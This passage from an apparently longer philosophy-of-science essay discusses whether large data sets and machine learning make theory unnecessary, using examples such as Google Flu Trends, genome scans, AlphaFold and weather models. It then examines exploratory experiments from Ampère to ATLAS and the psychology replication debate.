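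Anderson quoted Peter Norvig, then Google's research director, as saying "All models are wrong, and increasingly you can succeed without them." In *All we want are the facts, ma'am*, Norvig called the statement silly and said that he had never made it and disagreed with it. When Wired's fact-checkers asked him about a similar line, he had told them that if a model is going to be wrong anyway, a computer may as well learn it quickly from data instead of a person deriving it laboriously. When he later asked Anderson about the article, Anderson replied, "I was going for a reaction." None of this makes the argument wrong, and other people seriously held milder versions of it. For example, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Kenneth Cukier argued in a 2013 book that knowing what is happening is often good enough without knowing why.

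### What Google assumed

Google's engineers did rely on ideas about people. Their original ranking method treated a link as a recommendation, and gave more weight to recommendations from pages that were themselves widely recommended. This is a small theory of why people link. It became less true once website owners discovered they could buy links, and Google had to change its methods to discount them. Google's translation software learned from pairs of texts, so somebody had to know that one text was a translation of the other.

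Norvig acknowledged that his own work with large data sets relies on assumptions. One can build a spelling corrector from a large collection of text without employing linguists, but the usual method assumes that each word depends mainly on the few before it, that people's choice of words stays much the same over time, and that small slips are more common than large ones. Someone who tosses a coin 1,000 times, gets 513 heads and predicts about 50 per cent for the next toss is also assuming that the future will resemble the past and that the price of gold does not affect the coin. This is Hume's problem of induction, and the no-free-lunch theorems imply that no amount of data removes it.

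Venter also relied on biology. Inferring a new species from an unfamiliar sequence requires assuming that members of a species have similar DNA, and deciding how different two sequences must be to count as coming from different species. For bacteria, biologists commonly used a difference of more than 3 per cent in one particular gene.

These replies refute the claim that Google had no theory, but the theories are quite thin. One can assume that people make small slips more often than large ones without knowing any grammar, and the same assumption works in Welsh. Norvig thought that Anderson had noticed something important. He wrote that messy subjects such as human behaviour may have no equation as simple as Newton's *F* = *ma*. If the data are dense enough, it can be better to predict each new case from the most similar old ones, without first choosing the shape of the relationship.

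Another weakness of the appeal to petabytes is that the largest data sets often depend on theory for their contents. Carroll (2008), in *What Good is a Theory?*, mentioned the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, which would store about 15 petabytes of data a year but produce 10 petabytes a second. At those rates, it keeps in a year about as much as it produces in a second and a half. Physicists decide in advance which collisions look interesting enough to keep, and the rest are permanently lost. They found the Higgs boson in 2012 in data they had collected largely to look for it.

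### More data and more coincidences

Anderson thought that scientists distrust correlations because they might be coincidences, and that enough data would remove this worry. Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten accepted part of this argument in *The End of Theory?*, a reply on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, agreeing that enough data can rule out chance.

Calude and Longo (2016), in *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, tried to prove something close to the opposite. They relied on Ramsey theory, a branch of mathematics about how much order is unavoidable. One of its theorems, by Bartel van der Waerden, implies that any long enough string of binary digits contains three equal digits at evenly spaced positions. The string 01100110 has no such pattern, but adding a 0 puts zeros at positions 1, 5 and 9, and adding a 1 puts ones at positions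 3, 6 and 9. All 512 strings of nine binary digits contain such a pattern, and long enough strings must contain longer ones. These patterns appear in records of coin tosses as surely as in hospital records, so they carry no information about illness.

The theorem is correct, but the patterns it guarantees are short. A known result implies that a petabyte of binary data, or eight thousand trillion digits, need not contain even 54 equal digits at evenly spaced positions. No analyst would claim a discovery from 53 matching digits in a data set that large.

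Calude and Longo also argued that most correlations are spurious. They counted a correlation as spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database, and most possible databases, like most strings, are random, meaning that they cannot be compressed much. They noted that good compression programs shorten files by about 13.6 per cent on average, and that the chance of shortening a random string of 2,048 digits by that much is less than one in 10⁸². This counts against their conclusion, because it implies that the files people actually keep are nothing like random strings. The labels that Goldblum and colleagues compressed were not like random strings either, so it does not follow that most correlations in a medical database are spurious.

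Their argument about prediction is more helpful. Even in a world with fixed laws, the past may take a very long time to repeat. Suppose one urn holds 100 numbered balls and a second urn is empty. Every second, somebody draws a number at random and moves that ball to the other urn. On average it takes 2¹⁰⁰ seconds for all the balls to return to the first urn, which is about three trillion times the age of the universe. So if many quantities matter, an analyst will almost never find an earlier moment exactly like the present. She has to treat some differences between then and now as unimportant, and she cannot learn which ones from the data alone, without making some assumption about them.

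In practice, coincidences do most harm when many comparisons are made. Felten is right if "more data" means more observations of the same two things, but large data sets often cover more things as well, which produces more coincidences. Suppose we have a million random, unrelated measurements on each of 1,000 people. There are about 500 billion pairs of measurements, and the strongest correlation among them will be a little over 0.2, on a scale where 1 is perfect. With a million people instead of 1,000, it will be about 0.007.

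### Google Flu Trends

Google ran into this problem with Flu Trends, which it launched a few months after Anderson's article. The program used people's searches to estimate what share of visits to American doctors was for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published the official figures after a delay of about two weeks. Google's engineers chose 45 search terms by comparing 50 million terms with 1,152 official data points, rather than by guessing what people with flu would search for.

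With so many search terms and so few data points, some terms were bound to match well despite having nothing to do with flu. The points were also less informative than their number suggests, because they came from a few winters, and anything that rises every winter will fit them fairly well, as searches about high-school basketball did. The engineers removed such terms by hand, which meant using what they knew about basketball and flu. In 2009 a new strain of flu spread outside the usual season, and the program missed it completely because it had been detecting winter as well as flu.

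Google revised the program, which then began to estimate too high instead of too low. In February 2013, Nature reported that its estimate was more than double the CDC's. Between August 2011 and September 2013, its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. Projecting forward from the CDC's own figures, even three-week-old ones, would have been more accurate. The program's average error was 0.486 percentage points, compared with 0.311 for a forecast that used only older CDC figures and the time of year.

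The later errors most likely occurred because Google had changed its search engine. In 2011 it began to suggest related searches, and in 2012 it began to offer possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". Both changes probably led more people to search for flu without any more of them having it. The program's accuracy depended on the relationship between searching and being ill staying the same, but Google's efforts to improve its service were changing that relationship.

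The failure of Google Flu Trends counts less against data-driven methods than people often suggest. A forecast that combined Flu Trends with the CDC's figures had an average error of 0.232 percentage points, lower than either alone, so the searches contained useful information. The engineers' mistake was to use them without the CDC's figures. Flu Trends is also a poor test of what petabytes of data can do, since it had 50 million candidate search terms but only 1,152 data points to check them against.

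### Correlation and cause

Felten thought that Anderson had misunderstood why scientists distrust correlations. Suppose people who eat spinach have stronger muscles, in a sample so large that this cannot be chance. Spinach may make people strong, or people in poor health may have weak muscles and also dislike spinach. Spinach might even be bad for them, and then advising everybody to eat more of it would do harm. More data of the same kind would not settle the matter, because it would only make the estimate of the correlation more precise.

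People who eat a lot of fruit and vegetables containing beta-carotene get less lung cancer, and many researchers once hoped that beta-carotene pills would prevent the disease. In a Finnish trial of about 29,000 male smokers, reported in 1994, those who received the pills got 18 per cent more lung cancer than those who did not. The correlation between diet and lung cancer was real, but it did not predict the effect of the pills.

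Whether one needs to know the cause of a correlation depends on what one wants to do. Pigliucci (2009), in *The end of theory in science?*, was scathing about Anderson's grasp of science. Anderson had remarked that nobody needs to know why people do what they do, and Pigliucci replied that sometimes we do and sometimes we don't. An insurer can set premiums from a correlation without knowing its cause, because it only has to predict. A doctor who prescribes a treatment changes the conditions that produced the correlation, so it may no longer hold. Google often only has to predict, and when it needs to know a cause, it can run an experiment by showing different advertisements to different users. Anderson's examples therefore come from a business where causes are either unimportant or easy to find out.

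Carroll, a physicist, objected for a different reason. Johannes Kepler found three rules that fitted Tycho Brahe's records of the planets, one of which is that each planet moves in an ellipse. Isaac Newton later derived all three from his laws of motion and gravity, which apply to much more than planets. Carroll thought that Newton had given us understanding, which he regarded as the point of science, and that Anderson wanted to go back to Kepler. Carroll describes well what would be lost, but someone who only wants to predict the position of Mars could reasonably accept that loss.

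Anderson's remarks about physics also weaken his argument. If physicists have drifted into speculation because they lack data, as he claimed, more data would presumably give them better theories. Felten made this point and expected an age of large data sets to be the greatest ever for theory.

### Genes for depression

The best evidence for Anderson's side comes from the study of genes and disease, which he mentioned only in passing. Until the mid-2000s, most researchers looking for genes that affect a condition chose a few candidates in advance, based on what they knew of its biology. For depression, an obvious candidate was the gene for the serotonin transporter, a protein that many antidepressants act on. A 2003 study of 847 people reported that those with a short version of this gene were more likely to become depressed after stressful events. Hundreds of papers on this gene and others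 followed.

Once chips that read DNA at hundreds of thousands of places became cheap, researchers no longer had to choose which genes to study in advance. In a genome-wide association study, or genome scan, they compare people with and without a condition at every place the chip covers, and look for variants that are more common in one group.

In 2019 Richard Border and colleagues tested 18 candidate genes for depression, each of which researchers had studied at least ten times, in samples of between 62,138 and 443,264 people. They fixed their analyses in advance and tried several definitions of depression, including lifetime diagnosis, current severity and repeated episodes. They also checked whether the genes mattered only in people who had suffered childhood abuse or poverty, as some earlier researchers had thought. They found no clear evidence that the genes affected depression, either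 on their own or in combination with such experiences. As a group, the 18 genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes.

Genome scans did much better. In the same year, David Howard and colleagues combined scans of about 807,000 people and found 102 variants associated with depression. In a separate sample of 1.3 million people, 87 of the 102 associations were replicated. Each variant has a tiny effect, which helps explain why studies of a few hundred people had been finding mostly noise.

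The earlier researchers used small samples and lenient statistical tests, and journals preferred positive results, so we cannot simply blame theory for their errors. A researcher with 400,000 participants and a bad theory would have found nothing. Border and colleagues also tested hypotheses named in advance, very strictly, although they used large general-purpose data sets that other people had collected. Candidate genes have also worked well where people understood the biology. The blood thinner warfarin blocks a known enzyme, and variants in the gene for that enzyme explain roughly a quarter of the variation in the dose that patients need. Later genome scans identified the same gene. Nobody understood depression well enough to choose candidate genes that reliably, so it was better not to choose them in advance.

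A genome scan still assumes a good deal:

- Somebody has decided who counts as depressed. Na Cai and colleagues (2020) found that when researchers rely on a brief questionnaire answer instead of full diagnostic criteria, the variants they find are less specific to depression.
- The chip reads only a small fraction of the genome. Researchers infer much of the rest from the fact that people tend to inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together.
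- The two groups must not differ in ancestry in a way that produces false associations. A careless scan for the use of chopsticks would find many variants that are merely common in East Asia. Researchers correct for this statistically.
- Most scans treat each variant separately and suppose that two copies have twice the effect of one.
- By convention, an association counts only if data at least as striking would arise by chance less than once in 20 million tests. That threshold is the usual 5 per cent divided by about a million independent places in the genome. Without it, a scan would produce some 50,000 false associations.

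People also need theory to interpret the results. The first variants linked to obesity in scans lie inside a gene called *FTO*, so researchers spent years studying what *FTO* does. In 2014 another group found evidence that the variants act on a different gene, about half a million DNA letters away.

Most of these assumptions come from genetics or statistics and would apply equally well to a study of diabetes. Only the diagnosis involves a theory of depression. So a genome scan is nearly hypothesis-free, in the middle sense, about depression, but far from it about human heredity, because the whole procedure depends on knowing how people inherit DNA.

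### Where philosophers put the theory

The philosopher Sabina Leonelli has studied how biologists prepare data for others to use. A laboratory's measurements of a plant gene, for example, make little sense to outsiders until curators have prepared them. Curators take the measurements out of their original setting, attach standard terms for what the gene does and where in the cell it acts, and record how the laboratory obtained them, so that other researchers can judge whether the data suit their purposes. The choice of terms reflects current theory, and scientists in different fields may use the same word differently. Leonelli also pointed out that databases contain a small and odd selection of biological work. That selection often depends on money, politics and technical convenience, in ways that people who later search the database can hardly reconstruct.

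In 2012 the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements, a project of more than 400 scientists, reported that about 80 per cent of the human genome had a biochemical function, when many biologists had thought that most of it was junk. That figure depended on the project's definition, which counted a stretch of DNA as functional if it took part in reproducible biochemical activity, such as binding a protein. The biologist Michael White and his team then made 1,300 random DNA sequences and found that most of them would pass as functional by this kind of standard. Anyone who searched the project's database for patterns in "functional" DNA would therefore have relied on its definition of the word.

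Pietsch can accept nearly all of Leonelli's evidence about how data reach the analyst, since it concerns the theory that frames a research question. In his terms, a genome scan is "externally" theory-laden, because someone chose what to measure, but "internally" almost free of theory, apart from its assumption about two copies.

Andrews thinks that claiming large data sets make theory unnecessary encourages bad science. Andrews uses "theory-free ideal" for the belief that scientists should minimise or eliminate theory when they learn from data. Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024) argue in *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* that this ideal conceals the theory that scientists cannot avoid using, so those who believe they have no theory will not examine it.

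Andrews supports this with two cases. The good one is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Its designers used a great deal of biology. They gave it related sequences from other species, because amino acids that change together in evolution often touch in the folded protein. They also supplied known structures of similar proteins and penalised predictions with impossible chemical bonds.

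In one bad case, researchers measured the activity of thousands of genes in each of many cells, then used general-purpose methods to reduce the measurements to a two-dimensional picture. Clusters in the picture are supposed to correspond to cell types. The computational biologists Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tested these methods on a simple, known shape. They could not recover the shape from the picture, which also contained groupings absent from the original. People had recommended the methods partly because they seemed free of human bias.

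Andrews's warning about the pictures seems right, but the contrast between the two cases is weaker evidence than Andrews suggests. AlphaFold's designers had many thousands of proteins whose shapes experimenters had already determined, so they could tell when the program was wrong, while the cell biologists had no such check. The difference in success may come more from these known shapes than from the theory. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also relies less on evolutionary comparisons and drops the penalties for impossible bonds, yet it is at least as accurate. The program seems able to learn from data some of what its designers had previously built in.

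Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, separate building a model from using it. They count as domain theory not only the laws and models of a science but also its vocabulary and background assumptions. Even so, they argue, an engineer can build a machine-learning model without any. She receives a table of examples and chooses a measure of error, often the average squared difference between the model's predictions and the right answers:

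error = (1/*n*) Σ (*yᵢ* − *m*(*xᵢ*))²

Here *n* is the number of examples, *m*(*xᵢ*) is the model's prediction for example *i*, and *yᵢ* is the right answer. Training adjusts the model to reduce this error. The formula is the same whether *y* is a tumour's size or tomorrow's rainfall. Engineers once needed expert advice to decide which properties of the data to feed in, but modern neural networks mostly learn these from the data. To use a tumour model, though, somebody still has to understand tumours to know what a prediction means and whether to act on it.

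In a 2025 draft of the paper, Termine and colleagues add that whether theory *should* be present matters more than whether it is. They think philosophers have been too content to find some trace of theory in every step. If engineers can build models without domain theory, they can use the same methods in different sciences, and universities might train scientists differently.

Andrews could reply that someone had to choose the rows and columns of the engineer's table, and that this choice was part of building the model. The dispute is partly about when model building begins. It leaves open what a model has learned when nobody gave it a theory.

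### Whether a model that predicts well has found the law

In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested Carroll's example of Kepler and Newton. They trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, on simulated planetary orbits. It learned to predict the planets' next positions very accurately, even in solar systems that were not in its training data. They then gave it a small amount of further training to output the force acting on each planet. A network that had been using Newton's law of gravity to predict positions should have learned this easily.

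The network did badly. When Vafa and colleagues used a program to find the formula that best described its forces, they got an expression unlike Newton's law, and a different one for each sample of solar systems. They concluded that the network had learned many special-purpose rules instead of a single general one. In earlier work, Vafa and others had trained a network on taxi journeys in New York. It gave nearly perfect directions, but the street map implied by its answers included streets that don't exist. When the researchers closed 1 per cent of the streets, its accuracy fell to 67 per cent.

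A less damaging interpretation of the result about planets is that the network predicted orbits as Kepler would have, by working out the ellipse from earlier positions without any idea of force. Such a network would fail the test even though it had learned something real. But it would still have learned less than Newton knew, which was Carroll's point.

Pablo Lemos and colleagues recovered the law of gravity from data by assuming more at the outset. They trained a neural network on about thirty years of the movements of the sun, planets and larger moons. They built in Newton's second and third laws of motion and the assumption that physics is the same in every place and direction. The network learned the forces and the masses together, and a formula-finding program turned what it had learned into Newton's law of gravity. In *Big data*, Succi and Coveney (2019) wanted to tone down the boldest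 claims about large data sets and hoped for this kind of combination of data and theory.

Weather forecasting is a more practical test. Calude and Longo quoted physicists who used it as an example of the trouble with predicting from past data alone. In 2023, however, Google DeepMind's GraphCast, which learned from 39 years of weather data, beat the leading conventional forecast on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures. GraphCast does not contain the equations for air movement that conventional forecasters solve. But a good deal of theory went into its training data, a reconstruction of past weather in which European forecasters had used a physical model to fill the gaps between direct measurements.

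In 2025 Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues tested how well such a model could forecast a storm stronger than any in its training data. They removed all tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5 from a network's training data and tested it on category 5 storms. It predicted that a storm was coming but consistently forecast one that was much too weak. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean, the network could still forecast strong storms there to some extent, because its training data included them from other oceans. The equations for the movement of air apply to storms of any strength, including those stronger than any on record. A forecaster who relies on the network will do very well on most days, but she has most reason to check it against the equations when a storm looks likely to break the record.

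## Exploratory experiments: research that tests no theory

Genome scans and AI weather models work on existing records, but an experimenter can also change things and see what happens. In 1997 the historian of science Friedrich Steinle and the philosopher Richard Burian independently used the term *exploratory experiment* for an experiment whose designer is not trying to test a theory or hypothesis about its object. Hacking had already collected cases, such as Herschel's work on heat, to show that experiments have uses besides testing theories. Steinle and Burian tried to explain what experimenters are doing in such cases and why it often works.

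### Steinle's guidelines

In *Entering New Fields*, Steinle (1997) argued that scientists explore mainly when they have no theory of a subject, or lack even the concepts to describe it. They can hardly test anything then, because they can't state a precise prediction without words for what might happen. In *Challenging Established Concepts*, Steinle (2002) quotes the physician Ludwik Fleck, who wrote in 1935 that the newer a field is, the less well defined its experiments are.

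Hempel's ideal collector of facts had no theory either, but Steinle thinks that explorers follow a method. Slightly simplified, his guidelines are:

- Vary many different conditions systematically.
- Find out which conditions the effect needs and which only modify it.
- Look for stable rules, usually of the form "if this, then that".
- Find concepts or other representations in which to state those rules, and invent new ones if the old ones fail.
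- Build an arrangement that contains only the necessary conditions, so that it shows the rule as plainly as possible.

### Ampère and the compass needle

In July 1820 the Danish physicist Hans Christian Ørsted announced that a wire joining the two ends of a battery turns a nearby compass needle. Physicists across Europe repeated the experiment easily but had great trouble describing it. The forces they knew pulled or pushed along the line between two things, but this needle turned crosswise to the wire. If its north pole swung west when the wire ran above it, it swung east when the wire ran below, and it rose or dipped when the wire was to one side. In *Research Practice, Experiment, and Concept Formation* (2016), the introduction to his book on the episode, Steinle notes that reports often needed half a page to describe a battery, a wire and a needle. They gave the compass direction of each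 part and even the experimenter's position, and the result still applied only to that arrangement.

André-Marie Ampère, a professor of mathematics in Paris and a newcomer to electricity, began his own experiments that September. Blondel and Benseghir (2017), in *The key role of Oersted's and Ampère's 1820 electromagnetic experiments*, reconstruct them from his papers. Ørsted had found that a stronger battery turned the needle further, up to about 45 degrees. Ampère saw that the angle depended on the earth's magnetism as well as the wire, because the earth was pulling the needle back towards north. He mounted a needle on an axis that pointed along the earth's magnetic force, so that this force could not turn it. The needle then settled at right angles to the wire however strong the battery was, which showed that Ørsted's angle had varied only because the earth's magnetism was also acting on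 the needle.

Ampère also varied where he put the needle. Most physicists thought that a battery acted through its two ends, as electrically charged bodies do, in which case the effect should have weakened with distance from the ends. Ampère used a wire about twelve metres long and found that the needle turned by the same angle all along it. The needle also turned when he held a compass over the battery itself, where another physicist had denied any effect.

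Finally he laid the battery and the wire side by side, both pointing north and south, and put a compass over each. When he connected them, the two needles turned by the same angle but in opposite directions. In his manuscript he still wrote of two currents, one in the battery and one in the wire. By the time he published, he described a single current flowing around the circuit, north through one and south through the other.

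He could now state a single rule that covered every arrangement. If a person were lying along the current, so that it flowed from feet to head, and facing the needle, the needle's north pole would turn to that person's left. The rule replaced the half-page descriptions and did not depend on the compass directions of the apparatus.

"Left" in Ampère's rule has no meaning unless something passes through the wire in a definite direction, a concept that physicists had hardly used before. They had mostly thought of a battery as a jar of charge that emptied into a separate wire and then refilled itself. Blondel and Benseghir conclude that the concept of electric current took shape only through these experiments. Ampère also turned the compass into an instrument for detecting currents, which he named the galvanometer.

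This fits Steinle's guidelines well, but Ampère also had hypotheses. He soon came to think that electric currents inside the earth cause its magnetism, and that magnets contain small circular currents. He wound wires into flat spirals to show that they attract and repel each other as magnetic poles do. Blondel and Benseghir leave open whether he held a compass over the battery because he was trying everything or because he was already thinking about currents that run in closed circles. By his own account, he was checking a hypothesis that the battery acts on the needle as the wire does.

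Steinle, who worked from manuscripts unknown to earlier historians, thinks that Ampère had no clear research programme until the end of his first three weeks, and that he formed his main concepts before then. Hofmann (2026), in *The providential timing of scientific discovery*, counts exploratory experiments as one cause of Ampère's success, alongside his metaphysical beliefs and his position outside the leading school of French physics. Hofmann's view seems the safest. The needle on the tilted axis is a good example of exploration, while the two compasses look at least partly like a test.

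A year later Michael Faraday, then a laboratory assistant in London, explored the same phenomena with much the same method but reached different concepts. He discovered that a wire carrying a current circles a magnet, and he took this circular motion as the simple fact that explained the others. Ampère thought the simple facts were pushes and pulls along straight lines between short pieces of current. These starting points grew into two theories of electromagnetism, which physicists were still arguing about decades later. So careful exploration of the same effect can lead people to different concepts. In this case the difference probably came from the men's backgrounds, since Ampère worked in mathematical physics and Faraday in chemistry.

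Burian's example is the Belgian biologist Jean Brachet, who spent the 1940s finding out where nucleic acids (DNA and RNA) are in cells, with little idea of what they did there. He stained cells with a dye that RNA takes up, and treated other cells with an enzyme that destroys RNA before staining them. If the treated cells did not show the colour, then the colour in the untreated cells must have come from RNA and not from something else that takes the dye. He found that cells that made a lot of protein were rich in RNA, years before anybody knew that RNA carries the instructions for making protein. Burian stresses how Brachet checked one technique against another, while Steinle stresses varying the conditions.

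### Instruments that measure thousands of things at once

Charles Darwin's son George reportedly said that one should now and then try a crazy experiment, such as blowing a trumpet at the tulips every morning. Probably nothing would happen, but it would be quite a discovery if something did. In *Exploratory Experiments*, Franklin (2005) asks why scientists rarely follow this advice, and why biologists had begun to explore so much. She answers that scientists explore when it is efficient, which depends on their instruments.

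She compares two studies of yeast. In the early 1980s Lynna Hereford and her colleagues studied histones, the proteins that DNA winds around. A cell needs more histones when it copies its DNA before dividing. To make a protein, a cell copies the gene into messenger RNA and builds the protein from that copy. Hereford's group knew that histone production rose and fell over the cell's cycle. They wanted to know whether the amount of messenger RNA rose and fell too, or stayed steady while the cell used it at varying rates. They collected RNA from yeast every few minutes and measured it with a Northern blot, a technique that detects one kind of messenger RNA at a time. The amount varied a great deal, which supported the first explanation.

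By 1998 biologists had the DNA microarray, a glass slide with thousands of spots, each of which catches the messenger RNA of a different gene. Paul Spellman and his colleagues used it to track the activity of nearly every gene in yeast. They made about 400,000 measurements and looked for genes whose activity rose and fell with the cell cycle. They found about 800, while biologists using narrower instruments had found about 100 in two decades.

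A Northern blot can take more than a day, so one person testing yeast's 6,000 or so genes one at a time would need over 16 years. A biologist using this method has to guess which genes are worth measuring, and a theory helps her guess well. Franklin compares it to a clue sheet in a scavenger hunt. With a microarray, including an unpromising gene adds almost no work, so she has less need of theory. She may also find things that a theory would have led her away from. Hereford's group, for example, believed that only a small number of genes varied with the cell cycle.

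Franklin thinks that Spellman's group relied on *background theory*, here the general biology of cells and genes, but not on *local theory*, which concerns the particular things under study. The group knew that cells go through stages and that genes do much of their work through messenger RNA, but it had no hypothesis about any particular gene. Hereford had both kinds of theory, since she had good reasons to expect histones in particular to vary. Franklin compares Spellman's group to explorers filling in a gap on a map.

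The microarray let Spellman's group observe more, but they still had to decide what to do to the cells. To follow a cycle, biologists need a culture in which every cell is at the same stage, and the treatments that achieve this may themselves disturb the genes. The group used three different treatments, a cross-check of the kind Burian described. They also used existing knowledge to decide how much variation counted, choosing a threshold that caught most of the genes earlier biologists had identified.

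### How much theory an explorer may use

In 2007, the philosopher Ken Waters similarly distinguished experiments directed by theory from those merely informed by it. In a theory-directed experiment, a theory of the phenomenon narrows the search to a few possible results. Theory can inform an experiment without narrowing the search, for instance by explaining how the instrument works. Theory directed Hereford to histones but only informed Spellman's experiment.

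Waters had argued earlier that geneticists of the 1920s to 1940s mostly used their theory of inheritance as a tool. When they found a fruit fly with an odd eye colour, they bred it with others to find out which gene had changed and which chromosome it was on. They took the theory for granted and used it to learn about other things, such as how a fly makes pigment, rather than to test it.

Elliott (2007), in *Varieties of Exploratory Experimentation in Nanotoxicology*, classifies exploratory experiments by their aim, by the role theory plays in them, and by how researchers vary the conditions. His own case concerns nanoparticles, particles less than about 100 nanometres across that manufacturers put in sunscreen and stain-resistant trousers. Toxicologists normally expect harm to grow with the mass of a substance, but a smaller mass of nanoparticles can do as much harm or more if its total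 surface area is larger. Halving the diameter of the particles while keeping the mass the same doubles the surface area. In 2005 a group of experts recommended measuring some fifteen properties of each kind of particle, including its shape, charge and storage history, because nobody knew which of them mattered. The table applies Elliott's scheme to the cases so far.

| Case | Aim | Role of theory | How conditions vary |
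|---|---|---|---|
| Ampère's needles | Find rules and form concepts | Very little, at least at first | One person alters an apparatus |
| Brachet's cells | Locate a substance | Background | Several techniques examine the same thing |
| Spellman's yeast | List the genes that follow the cell cycle | Background | One instrument measures nearly all genes |
| Nanoparticles | Find out what makes them toxic | A starting point that has failed | Many laboratories try different particles and tissues |

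Elliott worried that a category this broad might include almost every experiment, but he answered that many remain outside it. For example, Arthur Eddington photographed stars near the eclipsed sun in 1919 to test whether their positions had shifted by the amount Einstein's theory predicted or the amount Newton's did.

The philosopher David Colaço objected in 2018 to defining exploration by the absence of local theory. He thought that scientists often explore an object with a theory of that object, and that whether they are exploring depends on how they use the theory. A geologist may use a theory of how a valley formed to decide where to drill, and then record whatever comes up. She is not testing the theory, and it gives her no reason to ignore an unexpected layer of ash.

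### Which collisions to keep

Koray Karaca (2017) took this further with ATLAS, one of the large detectors at the Large Hadron Collider. Bunches of protons cross inside it up to 40 million times a second, and between 2015 and 2018 physicists kept data from about 1,000 of these crossings a second. Fast electronics and software select them using criteria that physicists set in advance, such as the presence of an electron above a certain energy.

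Physicists take these criteria largely from theory. The Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and their forces, predicts what ordinary collisions look like. Proposed extensions of it predict new heavy particles, many of which would decay into energetic electrons, muons or other recognisable products. So the selection of data depends on theories of the thing under study. Karaca nevertheless regards the selection as exploratory, because the physicists chose broad criteria to serve as many purposes as possible, rather than criteria based on one model's predictions. He calls a procedure exploratory if it extends the range of results that an experiment can produce.

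Even broad criteria exclude some events. Most are based on the assumption that the products of a collision come from the point where the protons met, so they might well reject a new particle that travelled half a metre before it decayed. Physicists have since added other criteria to catch such cases.

### Whether the category does any work

The historian and philosopher Jutta Schickore criticised this literature in 2016. She thought that Steinle and Burian meant quite different things by exploration, since Steinle described varying conditions to form concepts and Burian described checking techniques against each other. She also asked what exploration adds to our understanding of how scientists justify their claims. A follower of Popper could accept every detail of Steinle's history and say that Ampère was only forming concepts for hypotheses that he or others would test later. Exploration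 would then help people find ideas but have no bearing on whether those ideas are right.

Beauchemin and Staley, in *The epistemological significance of exploratory experimentation*, reply by comparing two kinds of search at ATLAS. In a targeted search, physicists start from a proposed new particle, work out what it would look like in the detector, and select the collisions that give them the best chance of seeing it. In the other kind, which physicists call model-independent, they select collisions that the detector measures well and look for any excess over what the Standard Model predicts.

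Beauchemin and Staley admit that the two kinds of search cannot be distinguished by their procedures. Both use the same stored collisions, simulations and statistics. Varying the conditions does not distinguish them either, because every careful experimenter does this to estimate errors. In model-independent searches, physicists also consult theories of undiscovered particles when they decide which types of collision to examine, and they use the results to rule some of these theories out. Beauchemin and Staley add that Karaca's definition is too broad, since it would include running the collider for another month, which also extends the range of possible results.

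Beauchemin and Staley distinguish targeted from open searches by what the physicist is trying to avoid. In a targeted search, she mainly wants to avoid announcing a particle that isn't there. If she finds nothing, she can say precisely which versions of the theory she has ruled out. In an open search, she worries more about missing something nobody had thought of, and she accepts weaker conclusions about each theory in order to cover more possibilities. The two kinds of search therefore succeed or fail by different standards, and she has to defend her choices with different arguments. Beauchemin and Staley think this answers Schickore, because one cannot tell whether a result is justified without knowing what the search was for.

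This is a good account of the particle physics. But on this account, exploration is no longer a special kind of experiment with its own method. That is a large concession, and I doubt a Popperian would be much troubled by the account.

An open search still tests the hypothesis that the Standard Model accounts for everything in the data. It is exploratory only in that nobody has said what would replace the Standard Model if it failed.

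### "Exploratory" in the debate about replication

Psychologists use the word "exploratory" differently. After many published findings in their field failed to replicate, reformers blamed researchers who noticed a pattern in their results and reported it as if they had predicted it. Suppose a psychologist compares two groups on 20 unrelated measures, using the usual 5 per cent test, and the groups don't really differ on any of them. The chance that they appear to differ on at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. If she reports only that measure, readers will think the chance of a false alarm was 5 per cent.

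In 2012 Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, one of the statisticians who later reanalysed the gorilla study, and his colleagues proposed that researchers register their hypotheses and analyses before they see the data. They would call registered analyses confirmatory and all others exploratory.

In *Toward a More Accurate Notion of Exploratory Research (And Why it Matters)*, Feest and Devezer object to treating exploration as whatever is left over when a test goes wrong. They write that nobody would send explorers to the Arctic without a plan or equipment, and that picking out a few striking patterns is not a systematic survey. The data behind such patterns usually come from an experiment designed to test a different hypothesis, so they cover only a narrow range of conditions. For Feest and Devezer, research is exploratory if researchers systematically vary conditions or models while it is still unclear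 which concepts apply. Theory may guide this work, as long as the researchers state it openly.

Feest and Devezer are right that good exploration takes more than leaving the analysis unregistered. But Wagenmakers was asking how much an analysis supports a claim, and they are asking what makes a whole course of research a good way to investigate something. A researcher who explores thoroughly by their standard can still fool herself if she uses the same observations to suggest a claim and to support it. Feest and Devezer also say that data can confirm a hypothesis whether or not the analysis was registered, provided the researcher is honest. This is true, but an honest researcher who has made 20 comparisons has to allow for all of them.

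### Exploring, collecting and testing

An explorer has no theory to test, and neither did the man who left his notebooks to the Royal Society, but she lets each result influence what she does next. Ampère, for example, had a reason to build his tilted needle only because the angle had varied with the battery. She also needs background theory to suggest which conditions are worth varying. Franklin thinks George Darwin lacked such theory when he played his trumpet to the tulips. Finally, an explorer should record the conditions that made no difference, because otherwise she cannot tell which ones are necessary for the effect.

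Exploration and testing can happen almost together if experiments are easy to run and the effect is strong. Each time Ampère moved the wire, his rule about left and right could have failed. Spellman's group could not test their choice of 800 genes this way, because they picked the genes out of the same measurements that supported the choice. In 2004 and 2005, three groups did similar surveys of another species, fission yeast. Their lists ranged from about 400 to 750 genes, and only a minority of the genes were on all three. Some of the differences came from the statistical methods, but a gene's place on one list did not settle whether it follows the cell cycle.

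Physicists at ATLAS built the separate test into their plan. In a general search published in 2019, they sorted collisions into more than 700 types and used a program to search for departures from the Standard Model in over 100,000 regions of the data. If the regions were independent, about 100 of them would show a one-in-a-thousand fluctuation by chance. So the physicists planned to treat a striking departure only as a reason to test that region again in new data, where they would be making one comparison instead of 100,000. No departure was large enough to follow up. People who search the inside of a neural network without a target also need a second test.

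### Which senses these accounts defend

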